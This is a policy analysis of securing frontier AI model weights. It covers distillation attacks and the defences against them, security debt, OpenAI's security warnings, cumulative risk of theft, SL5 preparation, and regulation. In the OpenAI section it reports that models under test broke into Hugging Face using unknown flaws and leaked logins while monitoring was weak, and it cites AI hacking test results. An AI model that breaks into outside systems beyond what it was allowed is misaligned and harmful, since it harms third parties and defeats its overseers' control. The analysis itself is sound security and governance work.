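| What the copier needs | A way into the network or the help of an insider | Many customer accounts, a model to train and the computing power to train it |
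| What the copier gets | The exact model | A new model that imitates part of what the original can do |
| Unreleased models | A thief inside the network may be able to reach them. | The copier can't question a model that isn't on sale. |
| Safeguards | The thief can remove them. | The copier decides whether to train any into the new model. |
| Main defence | Network security and control of insiders | Checks on customers, limits on use and shorter or altered answers |

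Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they make the copier's model clearly better at coding, hacking or biology. That is a small number of transcripts. If they average 5,000 tokens each, they come to 50 million tokens. The American agencies spoke of billions of tokens in their September warning about Chinese companies, and each billion would be 20 times that amount. A copier who spread 10,000 transcripts over 500 accounts would need only 20 from each, which looks like ordinary use.

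A model's reasoning is the most useful material for someone training a copy, because it teaches the new model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Agents also reveal some of their thinking in the short passages they often write between actions. Anthropic now uses a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to replace any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens from Fable 5 with a shorter paraphrase.

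Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on transcripts from its real service. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the trained models' gains in coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. A bug weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after launch. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them.

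OpenAI has had the same kind of leak. The security firm Xint found a flaw in compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers transfer one model's hidden reasoning to another. Townsend explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) that this could have made distillation cheaper.

As long as distillation remains cheap, commercial rivals have less reason to steal weights, because they can get most of a model's abilities without them. Expensive weight security is still useful against an intelligence agency that wants an unreleased model, or anyone who needs the original at full strength, though it may be pointless against a commercial competitor once the model has been on sale for months.

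Anthropic also warns that every obstacle to distillation makes theft more attractive by comparison. Suppose an exact copy of a model is worth $200 million to a rival, and distillation yields half of that value for $20 million, a gain of $80 million. A theft that costs $50 million and succeeds half the time gains only $50 million on average, so the rival does better to distil. If new defences triple the cost of distillation to $60 million, the gain from distilling falls to $40 million and theft becomes the better choice.

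To prevent that, the company would have to reduce the thief's chance of success to below 45%. The real figures are unknown, and the risk of sanctions or prosecution might deter the rival. But a company that makes its models harder to distil should expect more attempts to steal its weights, and should strengthen their protection at the same time.

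## How do postponed security measures add up to greater risk?

A company can keep every defence it had three years ago and still be in more danger, because its models are worth more to a thief, attackers have better tools, and its engineers have a longer list of repairs they haven't made. Those repairs and the protections the company postponed are its security debt.

### How security debt differs from technical debt

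*An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* (2016) traces the phrase "technical debt" to Cunningham, who used it in 1993 for the long-term drawbacks of programming shortcuts that bring a quick benefit. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) divides the debt into principal, which is the gap between the ideal decision and the actual one, and interest, which is the extra effort of closing that gap later. Suppose a team skips a week of work to meet a deadline. A year later, ten other programs rely on the shortcut and the same job takes three weeks, of which one week is principal and two are interest.

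Programmers notice technical debt because it slows them down, but security debt can speed them up. A team may have good engineering reasons for letting every engineer read the whole code repository, but this also lets a single spy read everything. Security debt can lead to a break-in as well as more expensive repairs, and *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019) lists legal trouble and a damaged reputation among the possible consequences. A company may suffer no consequences for years, and when the break-in comes, other people may bear much of the harm.

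Unlike a borrower, who knows when a payment is due, a company that postpones a security repair does not know when an attacker will use the flaw. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) therefore compares postponing a repair to selling a financial option. The company benefits once, by releasing its product on time, and the attacker decides whether and when to exploit the flaw. But if a company shuts down an old system before anyone attacks it, postponing the repair saved money.

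### How long do known flaws stay open?

Frontier AI companies don't appear to publish how long their known flaws stay open. Measurements of other software suggest weeks or months, with some flaws staying open much longer.

In 2025, organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures reported by Sistany. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The number of cases grew by 78%, and teams handled each case about as quickly as before but reached a smaller share of them, so laziness doesn't seem to explain the decline.

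Those figures are about organisations installing repairs, but software makers also need time to write them. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found that flaws in Apache's widely used free software took a median of 99 days to repair after disclosure, and some took more than 1,000. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 3,094 flaws in which over a quarter were still unrepaired 30 days after disclosure.

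Flaws in software written for AI aren't obviously repaired any faster. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tracked 53 flaws in programs that connect AI models to outside tools. Repairs took 37 days on average, and the flaws still unrepaired when data collection ended had been public for an average of 92 days.

These statistics cover only public flaws, so they may be a poor guide to the flaws on a company's private list. Attackers are less likely to know about a private flaw, but customers who don't know about it can't press the company to repair it. The statistics also leave out protections that a company never built, such as a barrier between two networks.

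### Four ways the risk grows

Unrepaired flaws accumulate whenever a company finds flaws faster than it repairs them. If it finds 100 a month and repairs 90, it has 360 open flaws after three years. Sistany argues that the leftover flaws tend to be the serious ones, because teams do the easy repairs first. Updating an old component may take an hour, while separating two systems with too much access to each other may take months, and a flaw there exposes everything behind it. Some flaws that are easy to repair are also very valuable to attackers, however. The list of open flaws is also worth stealing, because a thief could use it to locate confirmed flaws exactly.

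Systems also come to depend on insecure designs. To split a repository that thousands of people use, engineers have to find every program that reads across the new boundaries and give its owners another way to work. Every program added while the split is postponed makes the job bigger. Delay therefore makes the existing risk more expensive to remove, even if it doesn't make an attack more likely. Sistany points out that companies rarely recalculate the cost of a repair they have already declined.

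Postponing a security measure becomes riskier as the assets it would protect become more valuable. A weakness that exposed an early chatbot in 2022 may expose a model that speeds up AI research in 2026, which gives a foreign government a much better reason to spend a year trying to get into the same network.

A company's old judgements about which flaws are harmless go out of date as attackers improve. Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of products, lets a product keep known flaws if only an attacker with unusual skill and time could use them. Sistany notes that nobody reopens a certificate when attacks become easier. AI is making them easier. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites British government tests in which Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier.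 Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three out of ten attempts, although nobody was defending that network.

These effects multiply. The expected loss is roughly eight times as large if a company has twice as many usable flaws, attackers are twice as likely to exploit each one, and the stolen model would do twice the damage.

AI also helps defenders. Mosk studied the large American firms that got early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in free software. Compared with Chinese technology firms, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, without taking longer to repair them. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.4%. This is good evidence that AI can shrink security debt, though the study covers only publicly disclosed flaws and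 doesn't show whether customers installed the repairs.

The firms in that study also had a model that attackers lacked. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that other companies have since released free models whose hacking abilities are only a few months behind the best. A company with the best models can use them to find its own flaws first, but it loses that head start if it puts off fixing the flaws for a year.

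### OpenAI's warnings and repairs

OpenAI is the best documented case of security debt at a frontier AI company. A November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne, described years of internal warnings. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns with top executives and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

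The evidence varies from claim to claim.

| Claim | Who made it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Staff warned leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out. | Five unnamed people | It says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. |
| Most code was in one repository, where staff could see projects unrelated to their work. | The same five people | It keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and the shared one contains no model weights. |
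| Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, two common office tools. | The same five people | It has restricted access to sensitive work. One of the five agrees. |
| The company didn't regularly review the security of its internal test environments. | Reuters' unnamed sources | It now reviews its internal tools regularly. |
| In August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of production engineers to security infrastructure. | One unnamed person | It says 25% of its product engineers took part in a security sprint. |

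The last claim appears to have better support than a single unnamed source. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), OpenAI gave its own figure on 2 November, the day before Reuters published. But taking part in a sprint could mean a few weeks of extra work, a much smaller commitment than a reassignment.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. This is his interpretation of what executives want, and he resigned in April 2026, before the August effort. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann responded to the general criticism by saying that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions show its security programme identifying and responding to risks.

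In emails seen by The New York Times, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The Straits Times carried the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reports that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, models under test broke into Hugging Face.

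Better monitoring might have shortened that incident, which OpenAI took a week to understand. It is harder to say whether finishing postponed security work would have prevented it. Brockman writes that the models combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet. Nobody can plan to fix a flaw they don't know about, but the owner of leaked login details can cancel them.

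OpenAI then fixed some of its postponed security problems very quickly. *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The company started from a backlog of existing findings and added new ones, but it doesn't say how many of the 53 were old. If many were, they had stayed open for lack of attention, since engineers could close them within hours once told to.

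The sprint also showed how a company can overestimate its progress. OpenAI found that some repairs engineers had merged into the code weren't running on its machines, so they gave no protection against attackers.

Neither this evidence nor the recording-device case proves that the weaknesses led to a theft. Closing dozens of separate flaws in a day was easier than splitting up the shared code, which takes far longer. Each month of work by 250 people is about 21 person-years.

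OpenAI says its coding model, Codex, wrote all the patches in the sprint, which no model could have done in 2022. A manager who postponed a routine repair from 2022 to 2026 may therefore have saved engineers some time, but left the security hole open for four more years.

### Aschenbrenner's warnings

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known early complaint about OpenAI's security. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff that a hacker had got into its internal messages, but it didn't tell the public or the FBI, according to two unnamed people cited in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer information was missing. Aschenbrenner later argued in a memo to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing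 its secrets.

OpenAI later fired him and said the firing had nothing to do with his security concerns, Newser reports. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, disputed his description of the company's security and said that OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 break-in and told its board about it before he joined. Its head of security, Matt Knight, said the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT, according to CryptoSlate, though it could have started early and still invested too little.

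After leaving, Aschenbrenner extended the criticism to the whole industry in Situational Awareness. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and that a spy could learn a lot at parties in San Francisco or by looking through office windows. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

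That period ended in 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether he was right. Free models are only months behind the best ones, which is consistent with his prediction, but distillation, published research and good independent work could also explain it. His argument about timing has held up better. He wrote in 2024 that protecting weights from states would require new hardware, different data centres and several rounds of trial and error, so companies that expected extremely powerful AI within three or four years had to start immediately. More than two years later, reviewers still place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

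### What do small yearly risks add up to?

A modest yearly risk becomes a large one if it continues or grows. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of a serious theft in each of four years, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

If the yearly chance of a successful attack stays at 5%, the chance of at least one in four years is about 19%. If the yearly chance rises from 5% to 8%, 12% and then 18% as attackers improve and the models become more tempting targets, the four-year chance is about 37%. These yearly percentages are invented because nobody knows the real ones. The next table keeps the rising chances and assumes that strong protection, once in place, would cut the yearly chance to 2%.

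| When strong protection starts | Chance of at least one theft in four years |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 8% |
| After one year | 11% |
| After two years | 16% |
| After three years | 25% |
| Never | 37% |

Waiting one year adds only 3 percentage points to the risk, while never buying protection adds 12 points more than waiting three years. So a company that expects much better protection to be on sale next year might reasonably wait, provided it buys that protection then.

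The damage from a theft can grow as well. If a stolen model would cause $1 billion of harm in the first year, and this doubles each year, the expected harm over the four years is $2.13 billion, about two-thirds of it from the fourth year. If the annual chance of theft stayed at 5% and the harm at $1 billion, the total would be only $200 million. When both rise, a company should prioritize strong protection by year four and can accept more risk in year one.

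### Why can't a company undo an earlier theft?

A company can't recall stolen model weights the way it can change a leaked password. If it repairs a hole in its network after two years, it prevents later thefts through that hole, but anyone who stole the model in the meantime still has it. An intruder may also have left another way in, which the repair wouldn't remove.

But a stolen model loses value as better ones become common. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in Situational Awareness that securing weights didn't matter much in 2024, because GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China. The 37% above overstates the danger in one way, because it includes the theft of a first-year model that may be nearly worthless by the fourth year.

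How much a delay in security matters depends on what a thief does with a stolen model before it goes out of date. A thief who wants a hacking tool has to use it before defenders get equally good tools. A state that steals a model able to do AI research could use it to build a successor, which would stay valuable after the stolen model is out of date. Research insights can stay useful for longer than model weights. Aschenbrenner thought that companies needed to protect insights years earlier than weights, because the companies were already developing the key methods for later models.

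### Keeping the option of strong security open

The buildings, hardware and vetted staff that SL5 needs take years to arrange, and the SL5 Task Force warns that such capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". A chip maker settles a chip's design years before selling it, so an AI company that wants a security feature has to request it while the design can still change, because spending more later won't add the feature to a finished chip.

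The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of a decision, which therefore depends on their preparing now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* earlier described the goal as three to six months. The task force thought that, if nothing changed, AI would probably reach the threshold for automating AI research before companies reached SL5. That outcome is getting closer, since Anthropic decided in November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research.

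Suppose the yearly chance of theft has reached 18% when a company decides it needs SL5. If it has prepared and needs six months, the chance of a theft during the switch is about 9%. If it starts from nothing and needs three years, the chance is 45%. For a company that would lose $10 billion in a theft, preparation is worth about $3.6 billion at that moment.

Preparing for SL5 is worth less in advance than it would be if the company were certain to need it. In an invented example, preparation that costs $500 million pays for itself only if the chance of needing SL5 is above 14%. If preparation costs $5 billion, it never pays for itself, as long as the company counts only its own losses. The cost of preparing therefore matters more to this argument than the cost of a complete SL5 data centre, which the company would pay only after it decided to switch.

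The companies have taken an easy first step. The SL5 Task Force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for contributing to the standard, although this doesn't mean that they endorse all of it. It would be hard for the companies to claim later that they didn't know how long the work would take.

### Could early spending go to waste?

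Early security spending can also be wasted, because nobody knows exactly what a company will need in 2029. In the example above, if the prepared design had a 50% chance of being useless, the chance of needing it would have to be 28% rather than 14% to justify the early spending.

The standard gives reasons for caution. It is version 0.1, and the SL5 Task Force says new evidence may change its requirements. The Task Force also thinks the government's rules for secure rooms may need an update for AI data centres, so a company that follows today's rules could build the wrong kind of room. The standard describes a possible alternative to some of the special chip features, in which engineers would let the machines run only a small set of programs they had checked for leaks. This would avoid the years of negotiation with chip makers but might be more complicated to run.

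AI could also lower the cost of security. Brockman expects models to write much safer code and to prove mathematically that software is secure, work that has been impractical for people. He says a publicly available model found 13 issues in his simple personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. If models can do the same for large systems, a company that spends heavily on manual reviews in 2026 will have paid for work that soon costs very little.

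This argument is strong for some measures and weak for others, so it doesn't justify postponing everything.

| Measure | What happens if the company waits? | How easily could early work go to waste? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing separate known flaws | AI may make the repair cheaper, but the hole stays open. | Easily, if the company soon replaces the system. |
| Dividing code and limiting access | More people and programs come to depend on open access. | Not easily, since nearly every secure design needs it. |
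| Finding and vetting staff | The company may not have enough trusted people when it needs them. | Partly, because people leave. |
| Building a shielded, enclosed site | Adding it to a finished building may be impossible. | Partly, if the rules or the site's use change. |
| Getting security features into chips | The company has to wait for a later generation. | Easily, if another design makes them unnecessary. |

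Dividing code and limiting access is the clearest case for acting early, because it needs no new technology, gets harder every year, and would be useful even if the company never built an air-gapped network. Custom chip features most clearly call for caution, though several companies could share the cost of requesting them. Enclosed buildings fall between the two, but a company has to decide about them before construction starts, whatever it thinks of the threat at that point.

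## Can rules, standards or government help change the trade-off?

A frontier AI company has reason to put speed ahead of security, because other people bear much of the harm if its model weights are stolen and its rivals gain when it delays. Fines and lawsuits can make the company pay for more of that harm. If a rule binds its rivals too, the company loses less ground to them by delaying, and public help can reduce what it spends on security. By late 2026 governments had tried some of these measures, but few dealt with the theft of model weights.

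### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach.

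| Law | Attackers it covers | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None in the Act itself. Its code of practice covers insiders, outsiders who are not states, and any other attackers a company expects. | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The duty began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026. |
| SB 53 | People inside or outside the company, with no level of skill given | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
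| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

No regulator appears to have fined a company under these laws for failing to protect its weights.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. A draft from March 2025 would have made RAND's SL3 the minimum, but the final code lets each company set its own security goal. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one already free to download, which is sensible because few thieves would want such a model. The code tells companies to plan for insiders. Anthropic signed it, although its 2025 security standard excluded many insiders from the threats it covered, and European regulators will have to decide whether that exclusion is compatible with the code.

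California's law makes a company's own promises enforceable but doesn't require stronger ones. A company that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 risks a penalty, while one that promises "layered defences" faces little risk because the promise is vague. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a spy agency quietly runs a stolen copy, the company may never have to report the theft. California still has choices to make about how to apply the law. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects those choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

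### How large would a penalty have to be?

In the invented Gordon–Loeb example, the company would be $661 million worse off if it raised its security spending to the level that is best for everyone. A $1 million penalty is far too small to change its decision. If the company had a yearly turnover of $50 billion, the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion. A fine that large would change the decision if the company thought it had at least a 44% chance of paying the full amount, but it probably wouldn't think so while nobody has settled what "adequate" means.

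A law can also help without large fines, by slowing all competitors equally. In the version of the example where each dollar of security costs three more dollars in delay, the company spends only $124 million on security. Suppose two of those three dollars are lost because rivals get ahead. If a common rule removed that loss, the company would spend $216 million, and the risk of theft would fall from 8.9% to 6.3%.

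This works only if each company knows what its rivals must do and believes that somebody checks whether they do it. The three laws don't provide that yet. A rule that every company must keep its model weights off laptops would reassure a competitor more than a general duty to be adequately secure.

### Washington's voluntary approach

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI. The order also makes protecting American intellectual property from foreign adversaries national policy, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But it expressly creates no power to require licences, permits or approval before release, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive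 Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The companies should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems.

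These terms cover dangerous behaviour by models. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a duty to protect weights from theft. Some controls would help with both, but a company could keep the accord's main promises and still be easy for a foreign agency to steal from.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements but leaves room for later laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

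The accord has at least led to deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor who could see a company's internal systems would be much better placed to rate its security than the reviewers behind the disputed ratings in the Financial Times. But the companies would have to ask the auditors to look at theft as well as the models' behaviour.

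The White House has also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards. Such a body could give companies the assurance they need that their competitors are also meeting the standards, provided it could expel members or publish their failures.

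Britain is also avoiding mandatory rules for now. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, offers to help companies develop practices that could later become formal standards, but it isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

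- The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

The powers that Hashim and colleagues describe are meant to stop dangerous models rather than prevent theft. Even so, the SAFE AI Act could change the trade-off more than a security rule would. If the government capped the pace of development, a company that spent a month isolating its network might not fall behind its competitors. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and companies expect powerful research models sooner than that.

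A separate Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A court could decide that this duty includes protecting a dangerous model from theft. The draft would also override state AI laws, so Congress might replace California's specific duty on model weights with a general one whose scope lawyers would dispute for years.

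Congress is also considering a bill under which the standards agency NIST would help companies counter foreign campaigns to copy their models' abilities through distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One of its sponsors argues that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. If such guidance makes distillation harder, the security of the weights will matter more.

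In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, the services that host models, and the businesses that use them to secure the systems they control. Including hosts is important because they also hold copies of the weights. A company in an assurance game would ask for such a rule because it could then spend more on security without falling behind. A large company may also favor rules that it can afford to follow but a new competitor can't.

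### What would a standard measure?

A security rule needs a standard to measure companies against, and AI companies don't share one yet. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) points out that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on at least six different standards and guides. Some of these are general rules for any organisation that handles data, so a company can meet them and still let hundreds of researchers copy its model weights.

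RAND's SL3 comes closer because it starts from the attackers a company should be able to stop. But Mitch and colleagues describe RAND's measures for each level as preliminary benchmarks that only roughly achieve it. Before a regulator could enforce SL3, someone would have to write a test for each measure so that two auditors inspecting the same company would reach the same verdict.

NIST has started to work on the computers. Its draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, came out in July 2026 and was open for comment until 25 September. They began with NIST's existing guidance for supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations, and looked for places where it doesn't suit an AI data centre. They found several important differences:

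- AI data centres contain far more specialised chips, of many kinds, with very fast networks between them.
- Their storage systems hold huge amounts of unsorted text, audio and video.
- The part of the system that lets users and outside networks in has much more to do than in a supercomputer.

Older security standards fit AI systems poorly. Conventional firewalls don't suit the networks between AI chips, and a security team can't cut off a storage system that has to fetch documents while customers wait for answers.

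The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to other NIST work. That excludes many of the slowest and most expensive parts of defending against state attackers. The finished guidance will also be voluntary for private companies, so by itself it won't change their incentives. It could matter a great deal if a law, a contract or an insurer later required companies to follow it.

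### Lessons from power stations, chemical plants and hospitals

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, each a set of rules with a body to enforce it, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Most of these regimes exist because somebody decided the market alone wouldn't make firms spend enough on security.

The electricity industry tried voluntary rules first. One company's failure can black out its neighbours, so companies had good reason to want common rules, but some didn't follow them. The industry's own standards body eventually asked Congress for legal powers and got them in 2005. AI companies, whose networks don't depend on each other in this way, have even less reason to follow voluntary rules on security.

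Nuclear operators need a licence and must report events that could compromise security. The regulator concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. This seems a good model for frontier AI, since there are few companies to inspect. It is less useful for deciding what inspectors should look for, because a nuclear plant changes slowly, while an AI company may rewrite much of its software within a year.

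The rules for chemical plants applied only to sites with certain quantities of dangerous substances. They set 18 security goals and let each site choose how to meet them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals for research. Requiring a fence would be absurd on an open campus, but locks on the building would be enough. But an official review in 2020 found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for these plants in more than a decade. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government could no longer enforce the rules.

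Organisations may neglect security rules when nobody checks compliance. In the early years of the American rules on patient data, officials relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When officials began auditing a sample, many of the organisations they audited lacked basic safeguards. The rules cover more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and was 60 at one point. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some didn't require a second step at login, and the department now makes many contractors pay for an independent assessment.

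Independent checks can fail too. Shops and banks that handle card payments use approved scanners to check their systems for weaknesses. Researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so firms could get a certificate while serious holes remained open. Security experts also told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules encourage firms to work through a checklist and stop thinking about attackers. A frontier AI company could pass an inspection of its passwords and cameras while an AI agent with too much access was reading every project.

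One remedy is to test a company's actual security as well as its paperwork. A regulator could hire skilled hackers to try to steal a harmless dummy file from the machines that hold the weights. Such tests are expensive and can miss weaknesses, but they are much harder to pass with written policies alone.

Mitch and colleagues also warn about the burden on small firms. Small health-care providers struggled to complete the required risk assessments because they had no experts of their own, and strict AI rules could keep new companies out of the market. California exempts developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less from its framework requirement. That is fair to most small companies, but if a company with 30 employees trains one of the world's best models, it may be the easiest place to steal one. The rules should therefore depend mainly on what the model can do, and the government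 could help small firms that can't meet them alone.

The study found too little public data on security performance to tell which regime protects best. It provides good evidence about how to get firms to comply, but weaker evidence about how many attacks the rules prevented.

### Four ways to organise it

Mitch and colleagues turned these lessons into four options for AI and judged each of them.

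| Option | Security | Compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sets and enforces standards for all developers of high-risk models. | High, with protection against states as a goal | High | High |
| The government buys AI only from developers it has authorised. | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| The industry certifies its own members. | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
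| Companies regulate themselves, with help from the government. | Low | Low | Low |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The White House accord is close to self-regulation, and the industry body that Clayton may allow would be a form of certification. Both are at the end of the range where Mitch and colleagues expect less security.

Enforced standards would include in-person inspections, government hackers who test the defences, protection for whistleblowers, and the power to suspend a company's operations. Of the four options, only this one would be mandatory for every developer of a high-risk model, so it would do the most to reduce companies' fear of falling behind a less careful domestic rival. However, it needs an act of Congress and a regulator that can compete with much higher-paying companies for security experts.

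### What could governments provide?

Governments know things about spies that companies can't easily find out. Mitch and colleagues suggest that governments share intelligence with AI companies and give them access to government vetting programmes and penetration testers, who break into a system to find its weaknesses.

In a classified briefing, a government agency can warn a company that a foreign service is exploiting a particular flaw or trying to recruit a certain kind of employee. These briefings cost little and hardly slow research. But the people who attend need security clearances, and a warning is of little use if they aren't allowed to pass it on to the engineer who could fix the flaw. Agencies could often solve this by telling the engineer what to fix without revealing how they learned of it.

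Government vetting can draw on intelligence files that a private background check can't reach, so it might find an applicant's undisclosed links to a foreign agency. It is slow and could exclude many foreign researchers, so a company might reserve it for the few dozen people with the most access to the weights.

Red teams, groups that imitate real attackers, are probably the most useful form of help. A government team that knows how intelligence agencies operate can show a company which of its defences would fail. It could also give officials a much better idea of whether SL3 is enough, the question that divided RAND's experts. The companies would have to trust the government with a list of their weaknesses.

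Paying a company's security bill would do little to ease the trade-off if security measures still slowed research, as in the example with costly delays. Public money helps more if it buys protection that is ready to use.

Nevo's proposal is meant to change this trade-off. The government would first support prototype SL5 facilities and then build full-scale ones that it would own, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Companies could use them when their models became dangerous enough, so each wouldn't have to design its own. A prototype would also produce measurements that companies haven't published, such as how much longer an experiment takes behind an air gap. It makes sense for the public to pay for these measurements once and share them with all the companies.

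Deciding whether to build the full-scale facilities is harder. Much of the money would presumably go on chips, buildings and power that companies would have to pay for anyway, so security would add less to their costs than the full price of the facilities. But the design could be wrong. Building prototypes first would limit the waste if it is, and would lose less time than waiting for proof of danger.

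### Customers, courts, insurers and investors

Large customers can make security profitable. Shops have to follow the card industry's security rules to take card payments, and cloud companies need a security authorisation to sell to federal agencies. But most customers care more about their own data than about the supplier's model weights. A bank, for example, may ask an AI company how it stores the bank's documents but not who can copy the model.

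Customers also want speed. Mitch and colleagues report that some federal agencies used cloud services that had not been approved for federal use when approval took too long. If government departments do that, private companies will probably do it too when a better AI model is waiting for approval.

Liability could have a stronger effect. In the Gordon–Loeb example without delay costs, outsiders bear $90 billion of the possible harm from a theft. If the company expected to compensate them for just a tenth of that, its best level of security spending would rise from $347 million to $516 million. But these claims would be hard to bring, because victims would have to show that an attacker used the stolen model, and the company would answer that it was a victim too. A company also can't pay more in compensation than it owns. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by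 their models, which is a different case from a criminal deliberately using a stolen copy.

Insurers could in principle charge companies with weak security more, and for ordinary break-ins they already ask whether staff use two-step login. But they have almost no past thefts of frontier weights to base a price on, and many policies exclude some attacks by states. If an insurer charges every AI company roughly the same, a company saves nothing on its premium by improving its security and may even take more risks. Insurance is therefore more promising against criminal gangs than against intelligence agencies.

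Investors may learn more once a company sells shares to the public. American rules require listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks, and to disclose a serious incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors). The government can delay disclosure on national security grounds. But a company can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed, and it might decide that secret copying by a spy agency isn't material.

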